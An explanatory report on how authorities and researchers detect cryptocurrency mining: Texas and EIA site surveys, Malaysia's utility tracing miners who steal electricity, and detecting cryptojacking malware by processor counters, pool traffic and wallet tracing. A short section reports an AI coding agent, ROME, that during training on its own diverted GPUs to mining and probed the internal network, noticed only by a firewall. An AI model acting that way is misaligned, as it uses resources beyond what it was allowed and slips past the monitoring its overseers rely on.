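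ASICs can't run AI models, but mining companies can offer a building with cooling and, most importantly, a grid connection, which a new project may wait three to five years to get. In the simplest deals, an AI company brings its own chips and rents space from the miner. Other miners have bought chips and sell computing themselves. IREN, for example, runs Nvidia chips for Microsoft. WhiteFiber, whose cluster of two linked data centres came up earlier, grew out of the mining company Bit Digital.

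Such a conversion can remove a site from the Texas register for two reasons. The site no longer mines, and it may no longer be interruptible, because AI data centres need steady power. The site's operator has to renegotiate its agreement with the grid operator, so somebody will usually know about the change. But Wu found that no public source tracks how much mining capacity has moved to AI. The estimate of 2,700 MW comes from listed companies' annual reports, so it leaves out private companies.

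Sites that combine mining with AI computing are hard to classify. Satoshi Energy wanted the Texas rule to cover only sites that use at least half their power for mining, but the commission said the law didn't allow such an exemption. A large mixed site must therefore register if enough of its load is interruptible. It reports its total consumption without separating out the mining, so adding up the register's figures would count some AI computing as mining.

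Projects that combine data centres and mining are still a small part of what developers plan to build in Texas. *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth* (Wang, 2025) reports that ERCOT had requests for about 226 GW of new large connections in December 2025. Data centres made up 72.9% of this, mining 8.8%, and combined projects 1.2%, or about 2.7 GW. Developers won't build everything they request, so these shares are a better guide to their interests than to future demand.

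### The 2026 surveys of data centres

By 2026, EIA was asking about data centres in general. National figures for their electricity use were also estimates, and some excluded mining. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) gives 176 TWh for US data centres in 2023, excluding cryptocurrency. When a total excludes mining, a mine that converts to AI adds to it even if the site uses no more electricity than before.

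The 176 TWh came from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) modelled their latest estimates from shipments of computing equipment, the power each device needs and simulations of cooling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* describes a Harvard-led study that worked site by site, covering 403 very large data centres that together used an estimated 82 TWh in a year.

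On 25 March 2026, EIA launched three pilot studies in Texas, Washington state, and Northern Virginia with Washington, DC. It had identified 196 companies with data centres in those areas and asked each company to report on at least one of its data centres (EIA, 2026). The questions covered electricity use, energy sources, servers and cooling.

This time the agency began with voluntary pilots. Its new administrator, Tristan Abbey, told Senator Elizabeth Warren in a letter on 9 April that the pilots would show which questions produced good data (EIA, 2026). A second round would cover at least three more states, and both rounds would finish by 30 September. EIA would then develop a mandatory national survey through the ordinary procedure. Warren had wanted a mandatory survey from the start. Her office complained in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*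 (2026) that the pilots covered only a fraction of US data centres and let a company report on just one of its facilities.

EIA proposed the national survey on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover every data centre designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment. EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year and estimates that each would take around 8.7 hours, far more than the half-hour estimate the judge objected to in 2024. It would publish only combined figures, which should ease companies' worries about trade secrets but would leave nobody outside the agency with a map of sites.

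Comments are open until 26 January 2027, and EIA plans to run the survey later that year, collecting data for 2026. The notice leaves open whether companies will have to answer, although Abbey had earlier planned a mandatory survey. Voltgrid News had found no published results from the pilots.

It is also unclear whether mining sites count as data centres. In the letter to Warren, Abbey described a data centre as a building, or part of one, that mainly houses computer servers and related equipment, and a hall full of ASICs may or may not fit that description.

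Other American authorities have started to ask electricity suppliers for this information. The Taiwanese news report *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026) describes two measures. On 1 December Congress passed a bill that would make EIA add computing sites to Form 861, which utilities already file every year. Federal energy regulators have also approved a proposal for utilities to report customers of 50 MW or more to a register of large loads. A utility knows who its largest customers are even if they never answer a survey, and those customers stay on its list when they switch from mining to AI.

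### When a list of sites is enough

An agency can count sites this way only if operators are willing to disclose them. EIA could find 137 mines because their owners had told investors, journalists or members of Congress about them. Miners in China after the ban, or in Kazakhstan's undeclared farms, published no such information.

The agency also needs the legal power to demand answers and enough time to use it properly. EIA lost its 2024 survey because it rushed. The ordinary process is safer but slow. Answers about 2026 will arrive in 2027 at the earliest, and by then a mining company could have moved its containers or leased its building to an AI company.

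An incomplete list is good enough if the agency only wants a total. A thousand unknown mines of 100 kilowatts each would add just 1% to the capacity that EIA found.

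## How Malaysia finds miners who steal electricity

Miners who steal electricity don't register or answer surveys, but their power still travels through the utility's cables. In Peninsular Malaysia the utility is Tenaga Nasional Berhad (TNB), the national electricity company, which has counted such miners since 2018. Malaysia has no specific law on mining. According to Daily Express' *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* (2025), the offence is tampering with a meter or wiring around it. TNB therefore searches for electricity theft and finds some miners among the thieves.

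### Comparing delivered power with billed power

Some electricity always turns to heat in cables and transformers, and engineers call this technical loss. Non-technical loss is electricity that a utility delivers but doesn't bill, mostly because of theft or faulty meters. To find it, engineers compare measurements from two places over the same period:

unexplained energy = energy through the transformer − energy on customers' meters − expected line losses

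A distribution transformer is the last transformer before the customer and typically supplies a street or a large building. A meter on it records all the electricity that passes through, including any that later bypasses a customer's meter.

Suppose a transformer supplies 100 premises that together use 2,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a day, and 4% of the electricity passing through it is lost in the lines. One tenant installs ten mining machines and connects them to the incoming cable ahead of the meter. TNB estimated that a machine uses 32 kWh a day (Sinnappan, 2021, *5,278 crypto-related electricity theft cases detected from 2018*), so ten machines use 320 kWh a day.

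| Energy per day | Before the miner | With the miner |
|---|---|---|
| Through the transformer | 2,604 kWh | 2,938 kWh |
| On the customers' meters | 2,500 kWh | 2,500 kWh |
| Expected line losses (4%) | 104 kWh | 118 kWh |
| Unexplained | 0 kWh | 320 kWh |

The tenant's own meter still records the lights and the fridge, so the bill looks normal. The theft shows up only at the transformer.

Engineers know the line losses only approximately. If the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 5%, the estimate of unexplained energy could be off by about 29 kWh a day, which is nearly what one mining machine uses. Ten machines would still stand out clearly. But for a meter at a substation that supplies 10,000 similar premises, the same percentage error would apply to a hundred times as much electricity, and about 80 machines could go undetected. The meter therefore has to be close to the customers.

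The utility also needs accurate records of which premises each transformer supplies, and meter and transformer readings from the same hours. TNB's *Advanced Metering Infrastructure (AMI)* describes smart meters that take a reading every 30 minutes, so engineers could compare their total with the transformer's reading for each half-hour. In the example, about 13 kilowatts would be missing at both three in the morning and three in the afternoon. If a household bypassed its meter to run air conditioning, the gap would change with the weather and the time of day.

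TNB was still piloting transformer meters in November 2025, according to The Vibes' *TNB reports RM4.57 billion loss from illegal electricity use in cryptocurrency mining* (2025). By then it had found almost 14,000 mining sites, so it must have found most of them in other ways.

### Narrowing the search to one building

Even a clear gap at a transformer leaves perhaps a hundred premises to check. TNB has several ways to choose among them.

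Besides readings, smart meters send the company event data that can reveal tampering. But someone who connects a cable ahead of the meter doesn't have to touch it, so tamper alerts are probably better at catching customers who slow down their meters than miners who bypass them. A photograph taken during a raid in Kuantan in May 2026 shows a TNB technician checking electricity diverted to a house from the main cable, according to Malay Mail's *Bitcoin mining electricity theft costs Malaysia RM700m a year, says deputy minister* (2026).

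TNB also analyses customers' consumption patterns. A steady load day and night is typical of mining but not unique to it. A sudden fall in recorded use may mean that somebody has bypassed the meter, or that a family has moved out.

Paria Jokar and two colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested a combination of these methods in 2016. Their system used transformer meters to identify suspicious neighbourhoods, then looked for unusual patterns in individual customers' readings. Using data from 5,000 customers and simulated thefts, it caught 94% of the thefts and wrongly flagged 11% of honest consumption. If that rate applied to the customers behind a suspicious transformer, inspectors would make about eleven unnecessary visits for every hundred honest homes, which is manageable for one street but not for a whole country. The system would also have trouble detecting a tenant who bypasses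 the meter on the first day, because there would be no earlier pattern to compare.

TNB keeps a database of the owners and tenants of premises where it suspects mining theft, and uses it to choose inspections. This should make it easier to recognise a miner who leaves one building and rents another, unless the miner uses a different name, as some do. According to Free Malaysia Today's *RM5.14bil losses for TNB due to power theft* (2025), complaints to TNB about forged identity documents fell from 92 in 2021 to 49 in 2022, and to three in 2024 after the company introduced biometric checks. The government also wants landlords to put electricity accounts in their tenants' names, which would make the database more useful.

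Neighbours can notice signs of mining that meters don't record. Bernama's *Bitcoin Mining* (2026) describes a raid on a mine in an unoccupied house in Melaka state, with cables hidden behind curtain fabric. The mine was disrupting the electricity supply to three nearby homes. Miners try to avoid neighbours by choosing new commercial or industrial areas with few passers-by.

The public probably reports only a small share of the mines TNB finds, but the published figures are unclear. In The Star's *Power theft soars 300% as illegal mining booms*, TNB gives an average of 1,699 mining complaints for 2020 to 2024, "with an average of 340 per month". Those averages are inconsistent, but 1,699 divided by five years is 340, so TNB probably received 1,699 complaints in total, or 340 a year. It found an average of 2,303 mining thefts a year over the same period, so complaints would explain only about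 15% of them even if each had led to a different mine.

However, one complaint can lead to a much larger search. *Malaysia Seizes 1,720 Bitcoin Mining Machines in Electricity Theft Crackdown* reports that police acting on complaints inspected 75 premises in one district and found miners stealing electricity at 30 of them. That 40% success rate is good for a search of this kind, but police still visited 45 premises where they found no miners stealing electricity.

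Arrests can lead to more sites too. In September 2021, police and TNB raided 30 premises in Selangor and arrested nine men, who then revealed other places where they looked after machines, according to Selangor Journal (2021). Splitting a farm among many buildings makes each one less conspicuous, but the person who looks after the machines may know all the addresses.

### Heat and the West Midlands raid

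Malaysian inspectors also use drones and handheld thermal cameras, according to Bernama's *DTM And Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026). The ten machines in the example would give off about 13 kilowatts of heat, as much as six or seven household fan heaters running constantly. VnExpress' *Malaysia cracks down on illegal Bitcoin miners after $1B in stolen electricity* reports that some miners put up heat shields or keep moving between empty buildings.

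Heat can also mislead investigators. In May 2021, West Midlands Police in England raided an industrial unit in Sandwell, near Birmingham, that they suspected was a cannabis farm. Many people had been visiting at different times of day, the building had a lot of wiring and ventilation ducts, and a police drone had detected considerable heat, which the powerful lamps used to grow cannabis indoors also produce. Officers found about 100 Bitcoin mining machines and no cannabis.

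The electricity network company found that someone had bypassed the meter and stolen thousands of pounds' worth of power. The evidence had correctly led police to a building with a large, concealed load, but they had to go inside to learn what the power was being used for.

Electricity theft is an equally ambiguous sign of mining. Miners accounted for only 8.3% of the meter-tampering cases that TNB recorded in 2020, which was twice their share in 2019. An inspector following up a case was therefore far more likely to find some other customer trying to avoid a bill.

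### What the Malaysian figures count

Malaysian ministers have given several figures for mining and electricity theft that seem to contradict each other. (In November 2025, RM1 was worth about 24 US cents.)

| Figure | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 13,827 premises, RM4.57 billion | 2020 to August 2025 | Premises that stole electricity for mining |
| 14,489 premises, RM5.14 billion | 2020 to November 2025 | Electricity theft, "mostly" for mining |
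| 5,133 cases, RM41 million | 2021 to 2025 | Theft by customers with smart meters |
| RM700 million a year | Estimate from May 2026 | Theft linked to mining |

Most of the 5,133 cases were probably ordinary electricity thefts by households and shops, not miners. The average loss was only about RM8,000 per case, compared with RM330,000 for each of the 13,827 mining premises. The cases can be mistaken for a count of miners because Deputy Prime Minister Fadillah Yusof presented them to parliament while answering questions about mining and electricity theft. The yearly count grew about fivefold, from 379 cases in 2021 to 1,900 in 2025. The largest increase came in the final year, since the count for 2024 was 1,298.

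Mining cases have a different history, but the reported figures conflict. Sinnappan reported 1,160 mining cases for 2018 and 610 for the first half of 2021, but TNB later gave 610 as the figure for 2018. The two numbers were probably swapped in 2021. In the same report, TNB said that miners made up 2.68% of its 23,796 tampering cases in 2018, or about 640 cases, which is much closer to 610 than to 1,160.

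With that correction, and with TNB's five-year average to fill in the missing years, the count looks like this:

| Period | Mining-theft cases |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 610 |
| 2019 | 1,043 |
| 2020 | 2,465 |
| 2021 to 2023 | about 2,200 a year |
| 2024 | 2,397 |
| January to August 2025 | about 2,300 |
| January to late November 2025 | about 2,970 |

So the number of mining cases more than doubled in 2020, stayed roughly level for five years and rose again in 2025.

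The last row depends on the total of 14,489, which news outlets described differently. The Star's *Power theft from crypto mining cost TNB RM5.14bil since 2020* (2025) reports that TNB "uncovered" 14,489 premises, while Free Malaysia Today reports that officials inspected them in 91 special operations. The Star's version is more plausible. If 14,489 were the number of inspections, finding 13,827 mines would be a success rate of at least 95%, far above the 40% that police achieved after complaints. Ninety-one operations also seem too few, since TNB and its partners carried out 92 raids in the first half of 2021 alone.

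The estimated losses are less certain than the number of sites. Between August and November 2025, total losses rose by RM570 million to RM5.14 billion, but the number of sites rose by only 662. That would be about RM860,000 for each new site, well over twice the earlier average, so the total probably includes a good deal of theft by people who weren't mining.

In Melaka, officials reported 30 mining cases and RM10.46 million in losses for 2024, then 85 cases and RM29.63 million for 2025. The average loss was almost exactly RM348,600 per case in both years. Losses vary too much between mines for the averages to be likely to match so closely: one Melaka house was costing TNB an estimated RM8,000 a month, while two shop units had cost it RM1.6 million. The totals seem to be the number of cases multiplied by a standard amount. If the national losses were calculated in a similar way, they add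 little information beyond the case counts.

The estimate of RM700 million a year is slightly below the average of about RM800 million implied by the 2020–2025 total, so it isn't evidence that theft has grown. At RM330,000 per site, it corresponds to about 2,100 sites, close to the number TNB finds in a typical year, so it may leave out undiscovered mines. Saaidal Razalli Azzuhri, a telecoms expert at the University of Malaya, similarly called the earlier total a likely lower bound in DW's *Southeast Asia grows wary of crypto mining* (2025), because it covered only premises that officials had found and inspected.

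Police have also seized surprisingly few machines. The Star's *Over 75,000 crypto mining machines seized, 629 arrested since 2022* (2026) gives the total up to July 2026. At 2,300 sites a year, that is about seven machines per site, although TNB said in 2021 that the average site had about 90. At an assumed RM0.50 per kWh, seven modern 3-kilowatt machines would take more than three and a half years to use RM330,000 worth of electricity. Either miners often remove their machines before a raid, or police leave many behind, or the loss estimates are too high.

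### More mining or better detection?

The number of mines inspectors find depends on how many exist and what share they detect. If 10,000 mines exist and inspectors find 20%, they record 2,000 cases. They would record 3,000 if the number of mines grew to 15,000, or if they found 30% of the original 10,000.

Fadillah attributes the rise in smart-meter cases to better technology, but much of the rise may come from having more meters. TNB planned to have 4.44 million smart meters by the end of 2024 and had 5.56 million in 2025, an increase of about 25%. Cases rose by 46%. If TNB met its 2024 target, cases per million meters rose from about 290 to 340. That increase could be due to better detection, more theft or both.

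Officials have usually attributed rises in mining cases to more mining. In July 2025, deputy minister Akmal Nasrullah Mohd Nasir said there had been 1,800 cases in the first half of the year and that a bitcoin price above RM500,000 was making more people willing to steal power (The Vibes, *Bitcoin power theft costs Malaysia RM4.8 billion, says deputy minister*, 2025). A Melaka official who announced a rise from 30 to 85 cases also took it as a sign of more mining.

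TNB recorded about 300 mining cases a month in the first half of 2025, compared with 200 a month in 2024. Price is a reasonable explanation for the increase, but more raids could have had the same effect. The flat numbers from 2020 to 2024 are just as ambiguous, because TNB was installing millions of smart meters by then. Either the meters did little to expose miners, or better detection made up for a fall in mining.

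To separate the two, TNB could inspect a random sample of premises every year, much as the inspectors in Zhejiang visited organisations they had no particular reason to suspect. It could also add up the unexplained energy at all its transformers, which would require transformer meters across the whole network. The total would include both traced and untraced thefts, along with theft by people other than miners.

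### How long a mine can run

In July 2026, police in Johor raided four rented premises where 71 machines had been running for about a month, according to Malaysiakini's *How crypto miners are stealing power in Southeast Asia* (2026). Other mines ran for much longer. VnExpress describes an abandoned shopping mall that was full of mining machines in 2022. The authorities closed the mine only in early 2025, after a video of it spread on TikTok.

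Landlords' bills also suggest that some mines run for a long time. More than 60 property owners in Perak received bills of RM30,000 to RM1.2 million for electricity that their tenants had used for mining. At RM0.50 per kWh, 90 machines of the kind TNB described in 2021 would take more than two years to use RM1.2 million of electricity.

The DAP, a Malaysian political party, argues in *Government should ensure TNB acts within hours to combat electricity theft* that smart meters should let the company respond to unusually high consumption within hours. That would work for a miner whose electricity goes through the meter, but a smart meter doesn't record electricity that bypasses it. A transformer meter could reveal the missing electricity within a day, but staff would still have to find the building and get permission to enter. Officials had court warrants for the seven premises they raided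 in Kuala Lumpur in July 2025.

The penalties may not deter many miners. According to Free Malaysia Today's *Govt forms panel to tackle electricity theft for Bitcoin mining* (2025), households that use electricity fraudulently face fines of RM1,000 to RM50,000 and possible prison terms of up to one year, while others face fines of RM20,000 to RM1 million and possible terms of up to five years. The Energy Commission's *Individual Found Guilty of Electricity Theft for Bitcoin Mining Activities Fined RM20,000.00* (2022) reports that in October 2022 a court in Ipoh fined one person RM20,000 for bypassing a meter to mine bitcoin, which equals the value of the electricity stolen by the small Melaka mine every two and a half months.

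Prosecution also seems to be rare. By November 2025, the authorities had opened 77 investigation papers, or about one for every 190 premises, though one investigation can cover several sites. Investigators often have nobody to charge. The Melaka house was empty when inspectors arrived, and the name on the account may belong to a landlord or to someone whose identity the miner has stolen. TNB can then cut off the supply and seize the machines, but the miner can start again elsewhere.

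### Miners who pay their bills

Comparing electricity deliveries with bills works only where customers normally pay. Kosovo banned mining in January 2022, during a power shortage, and police soon seized about 270 machines in Leposavić, in the country's Serb-majority north. Many residents there hadn't paid for electricity since the war of 1998–99, so unbilled electricity was weak evidence of mining.

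TNB found nearly all the miners it caught because they stole electricity. A miner who pays for electricity leaves no unmetered load at the transformer, no sign of tampering and no debt for a landlord to discover. The utility can still see a large, steady load on the customer's meter, as Chinese officials did when they checked miners' electricity accounts. But since Malaysia has no law against mining, TNB has little reason to investigate a customer who pays.

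The number of such miners probably depends on the price of bitcoin. At the revenue and hashrate of November 2026, a machine that needs 15 J/TH would lose money if electricity cost more than about 9 US cents per kWh. At RM0.50 per kWh, or about 12 cents, hardly anyone could mine profitably without stealing. If the price of bitcoin doubled and the hashrate stayed the same, the limit would rise to 17 cents. The machine's owner could then make a profit while paying for all the electricity, and comparing the electricity delivered with the electricity billed would no longer reveal the mine.

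## How mining on hijacked computers is found

Cryptojacking is mining with other people's computers and electricity without their permission, usually with malware. The machines may be in thousands of homes and offices around the world, and none of them uses enough extra power for a utility to notice. But each machine has an owner who would want the mining to stop and who can examine it, watch its network traffic and call in a security company.

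### How a botnet earns money

A botnet is a group of infected computers that somebody controls remotely. A mining botnet works like this:

1. Malware infects a computer and installs a mining program, often the same free software that legitimate miners use.
2. The program connects to a mining pool and logs in with an identifier, which is usually the address of the criminal's wallet, the account that receives the coins.
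3. The computer then works like any other pool member's machine, and the pool pays the wallet.

Criminals used to mine bitcoin on hijacked computers, until ASICs made ordinary computers useless for it. Most then moved to Monero, whose puzzle needs a lot of memory as well as processing power. Its developers have changed the puzzle from time to time to keep ASICs out. Monero also conceals who pays whom on its public ledger.

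Konoth, van Wegberg and colleagues (2019), in *Malicious cryptocurrency miners*, explain that criminals like mining on hijacked computers because a miner takes only processing time and electricity, so it can go on earning for months. When money disappears from a bank account, by contrast, victims notice and clean up their computers.

Smominru, one of the largest mining botnets, had infected more than half a million Windows machines by early 2018, according to *Smominru Monero mining botnet making millions for operators*, by the security company Proofpoint. Most of them seemed to be servers, and the largest numbers were in Russia, India and Taiwan. Proofpoint counted the infected machines with a sinkhole. To create one, researchers take over an internet domain that the malware contacts, so that infected machines connect to the researchers' server instead of the criminals'.

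Smominru's earnings were easier to find because the malware used a pool, MineXMR, that published statistics for each wallet. Anyone who knew the wallet's address could look up its hashrate and payments, which Monero's own ledger does not show. The operators had mined about 8,900 Monero, worth between $2.8 million and $3.6 million, and were adding about 24 a day, worth $8,500. The botnet had 526,000 machines, so each earned less than two cents a day.

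MineXMR banned the wallet at Proofpoint's request a few days after the sinkhole operation began. The operators registered new domains and started mining to a new wallet at the same pool. They recovered about two thirds of their earlier hashrate, so they had apparently lost control of a third of the botnet. Schick (2019) reported that Smominru was still infecting about 4,700 machines a day in August 2019, citing a study of one of the botnet's servers by the security company Guardicore.

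### Signs on the machine

Mining keeps a processor busy, so the victim may notice that the computer has slowed down. Monitoring software can flag high processor load, but load alone is a poor test. Video editing and games also use a lot of processing power, and some mining malware runs only when nobody is using the computer.

A better test uses hardware performance counters, which are built into modern processors and count small internal events, such as failed attempts to find data in the processor's fast memory. A mining program constantly repeats the same calculation, so it produces a steady, distinctive mix of these events.

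Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, tested this on two laptops with different Intel processors. They mined 11 currencies, each with a different puzzle, and compared them with 11 demanding ordinary tasks, including video encoding, a Skype call, a Netflix film, a computer game, a machine-learning program and a molecular simulation. For each laptop:

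1. They recorded every program 50 times, which gave 1,100 samples, half of them mining.
2. Each sample tracked 28 kinds of event for 30 seconds, with ten readings a second.
3. They summarised each kind of event with 12 statistics, such as its average and variance, so that each sample became a list of 336 numbers.
4. They trained a classifier on 90% of the samples and tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times with different splits.

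The better of the two classifiers was right 100% of the time on one laptop and 99.9% on the other. Five-second samples worked almost as well as 30-second ones. The classifier also identified the currency correctly about 99% of the time. It recognised Bitcoin mining programs that were not in its training data, because different programs for the same currency have to do the same calculation.

However, an event profile recorded on one processor model doesn't work on another, so a security company would have to record mining on every common model. The researchers consider this tedious but feasible.

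The even split between mining and other tasks also makes the results look better than they would in an office. If 10 of a company's 10,000 computers were mining and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would raise about ten false alarms along with the ten real ones. The test was also too small to show whether the error rate is that low, since 99.9% accuracy here means about one mistake in 1,100 predictions. A real computer runs many programs at once, and the classifier would have to check each one separately. Gangwal and colleagues suggest checking only those that use the most resources.

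Malware in full control of a computer can also interfere with any detector running on it. Cloud companies can avoid this problem by watching customers' virtual machines from outside. For ordinary computers, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil (2019) suggest in *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* that electricity companies could look for mining with smart meters, although the researchers knew of no such system. This would be much harder than finding the miners in Malaysia, because an office computer that is mining may draw 40 watts, about a thirtieth of what TNB estimated for a Bitcoin machine.

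### Traffic to the pool

Mining programs also have to communicate with a pool, and most of them use a protocol called Stratum. Konoth and colleagues describe the usual sequence of messages:

1. The mining program introduces itself to the pool.
2. It logs in with a username or wallet address.
3. The pool sets how hard a near miss has to be, depending on how fast the machine is.
4. The pool sends work, the program returns near misses, and this continues for as long as the machine is mining.

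Mining pools give faster machines harder work, so a phone and a powerful server send near misses at roughly the same rate. Each message is small and looks much like the last, so the connection carries a thin, regular stream of data for hours.

If a miner's connection to its pool isn't encrypted, a network administrator can search the traffic for Stratum's standard phrases. The administrator can also look for connections to known pools, as Chinese provinces did after the 2021 ban. But pools change their addresses, and some miners connect through relays. Most pools also now offer encryption, which hides the phrases but leaves the size and timing of each packet visible.

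*CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for encrypted mining traffic. In their data, more than half of mining packets were between 105 and 110 bytes long, compared with less than a tenth of ordinary packets. The detector groups traffic into flows, each made up of all the packets between one program and one destination, and computes statistics on packet size and timing for every ten packets in a flow.

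The researchers trained the detector mainly on traffic they generated by mining seven currencies, plus a public collection of ordinary traffic from 25 users. The data included roughly 770,000 mining packets and 800,000 ordinary ones. On the portion held back for testing, the detector caught 99% of the mining, and 99% of its alarms were correct. It also correctly identified the currency being mined 99.4% of the time.

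The detector was then tested on six hours of encrypted traffic from a university campus, in which only 150 of the 28,074 flows were mining. At a sensitive setting, it found 132 of them (88%) and wrongly flagged 3.85% of the other flows. This produced about 1,075 false alarms, or about eight for every mining flow it found.

CryptoCatch filters out false alarms by contacting each suspicious address and trying to log in as a mining program would. A mining pool replies in a format that an ordinary web server doesn't use, even if only to reject the login. In the campus test, this check removed every false alarm and kept all 132 real cases.

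A separate test of 149 pool addresses, including relays and private pools, got a recognisable answer from 147. The other two belonged to services for mining in web browsers, which seem to answer only registered users.

The check is also very quick. A pool usually responds within about a tenth of a second, and the detector stops waiting for other addresses after about a quarter of a second, so it could check all 1,200 or so alarms in about five minutes, even one at a time. In Malaysia, by contrast, checking a false alarm meant sending police and technicians to a building.

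The campus result is probably better than most network administrators could expect, because Shi and colleagues already knew the addresses of all the pools in the test and had trained their detector on mining traffic from the same network. Even so, the detector missed 12% of the mining. They expect it to have more trouble with traffic inside a virtual private network, where other data may surround the mining messages. Confirming that an address belongs to a pool also doesn't show who started the mining, so a computer scientist studying cryptocurrencies would look the same as a student mining for profit.

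### A few computers in Rio de Janeiro

*Crypto-Hotwire* (Coutinho, Pires and colleagues, 2021) describes the discovery of mining on the network of the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. The university received 144 notifications of mining between 17 January and 28 February 2018. Warnings came from other institutions, from government agencies, and from computers that were behaving oddly. A script on the network also inspected the contents of traffic for signs of communication with mining pools.

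The 144 notifications came from only about three computers. The script started a new count every midnight, so the same machines produced six or seven notifications on most days. Counting each notification as a separate case would have overestimated the number of computers mining almost fiftyfold.

After a notification, staff went to the computer, looked at its open connections, searched its files for words such as "Monero" and "Bitcoin", and read the browser history. In one case the history showed visits to the websites of two Bitcoin pools. The user had left a file of passwords on the computer, and staff used them to log in to the pools and see when each mining session had started and ended.

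In this case and others, the miner was probably someone with physical access to the computer. Reinstalling the software didn't always stop the mining. Staff did this on some machines on 24 January, and the mining was back the next day.

The researchers also mined Monero on three similar computers in a laboratory. These computers produced no more network traffic than ordinary desktops, and often less, so an administrator who looked only for heavy network use would have missed them. The researchers estimated that the electricity cost about ten times what the mining earned, so the miner could profit only because the university paid the bill.

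The university found these miners partly because they were careless. Coutinho and colleagues think miners who kept outside communication to a minimum would have been much harder to detect.

### The supercomputers of May 2020

In May 2020 several European research centres shut down their supercomputers after break-ins. TechRadar's *Hackers turn supercomputers into cryptocurrency mining rigs* lists machines at the Leibniz computing centre in Bavaria, the Jülich research centre and the Technical University of Dresden. The University of Edinburgh took Britain's national supercomputer, ARCHER, offline and had to replace every user's password and login keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

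The intruders used stolen logins to move from one centre to the next. Researchers often have accounts at several centres and use SSH keys, files that let them connect without typing a password each time. An intruder who copies an unprotected key can use it wherever its owner has an account.

High processor load would have been little help in finding these intruders, because a supercomputer is supposed to be busy. The best account of how a centre did notice comes from James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, gives the sequence of events:

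- Late on 11 May, Bath's supercomputing manager, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an e-mail about problems at ARCHER to a colleague.
- The next day, staff found that an account involved in the attack could also log in to Bath's machine, Balena. They saw no sign yet that anyone had taken full control of it.
- On the afternoon of 13 May, they concluded that somebody had broken in, and took Balena offline.
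- Just before midnight, another group of centres sent them a description of two files that the intruders left behind. One was a program called ".fonts" that gave its user full control of the machine. Davenport remarked that nobody had a legitimate reason to have such a file.
- Balena returned to service on 22 May, although staff still didn't know which flaw the intruders had used.

Bath's staff started looking because of a warning from outside. ARCHER's staff had also been warned from outside, after Jülich told the German branch of Cray, a supercomputer manufacturer, which told the British branch, which told Edinburgh. TechRadar reported at the time that none of the affected centres had published details, so it isn't clear how the first of them noticed. Davenport complains that some British centres kept information to themselves, and Bath's spam filter caught the response team's e-mails.

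The evidence that these intruders were mining is mixed. The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, described two possibly related incidents. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers in these incidents used some machines to mine Monero and others to relay the traffic. EGI (2020) wrote on 20 May that mining malware had affected the targeted facilities "in some instances". But a spokesman for the University of Edinburgh said that reports linking the ARCHER incident to mining were incorrect, according to The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). Davenport also doubts that mining was the motive and thinks it may have been camouflage. At least some of the supercomputers that headlines linked to mining were therefore probably not used for it.

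### An AI agent that began mining

A more recent case had no human intruder. A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba was training ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs computer code, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. *Let It Flow* (2025), the team's paper, says the alerts included attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the times with their training records and found that each burst coincided with sessions in which the agent was running code. The logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself, and the team found that it had diverted some of the graphics processors to mining. Nobody had asked it to, as Axios also reported in *This AI agent freed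 itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). The first sign of trouble came from a firewall set up to catch ordinary intruders, rather than from the measurements the team used to follow the training.

### Following the wallet

An administrator can use all of these methods to find mining on a particular network, but they give little idea of how much cryptojacking there is worldwide. To estimate that, researchers can use the wallet address, which criminals have to include in the malware or send to the infected machine so that the pool can pay them.

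Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil used this to measure more than a decade of mining malware. They began with about 4.5 million files collected between 2007 and early 2019, and kept those that showed signs of mining and that, with few exceptions, at least ten antivirus companies considered malicious. This left 1.2 million files. Then:

1. They examined the files' code, or used records of what the files did when someone ran them on an isolated computer, and noted which pool each one contacted and how it logged in. About 104,000 files yielded 16,050 different wallets, e-mail addresses and other identifiers.
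2. They grouped files into campaigns if they shared a wallet, a download server or other infrastructure.
3. They looked up every wallet at all the main pools that published payments, and repeated this for ten months.
4. They added up what the pools had paid to each campaign.

Researchers found payments to 2,235 Monero-mining campaigns, totaling about 741,000 Monero, or 4.4% of the Monero in circulation. The ten largest campaigns earned 60% of the total, while about 90% of campaigns earned less than 100 Monero each. The largest, which the researchers named Freebuf, received more than 163,000 Monero in about three years.

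The researchers put the total at $58 million, but that figure is much less certain than the amount in Monero, because nobody knows when the criminals sold their coins. In an extreme example from Konoth and colleagues, one family of malware had earned 58,577 Monero, worth about $88,000 at the price when the attack began and $8.2 million in September 2017.

Even so, payments are much better evidence than researchers have for mining in web browsers, where a script on a website uses the visitor's processor while the page is open. To estimate earnings from browser mining, researchers have had to guess how many people visit each site, how long they stay and how fast their computers are. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil consider such estimates unreliable.

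The researchers' total is probably too low, because it leaves out malware that antivirus companies hadn't recognised and pools that don't publish payments. A few wallets may have received coins that their owners mined on their own machines, but the researchers think this is unlikely.

A wallet's income also doesn't show how many computers are mining for it, because the reward for the same work changes as other miners join or leave. Mining pools have better information. One pool operator told the researchers that two of the Freebuf campaign's wallets had received work from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. However, a campaign that sent all its work through one relay would show only one address.

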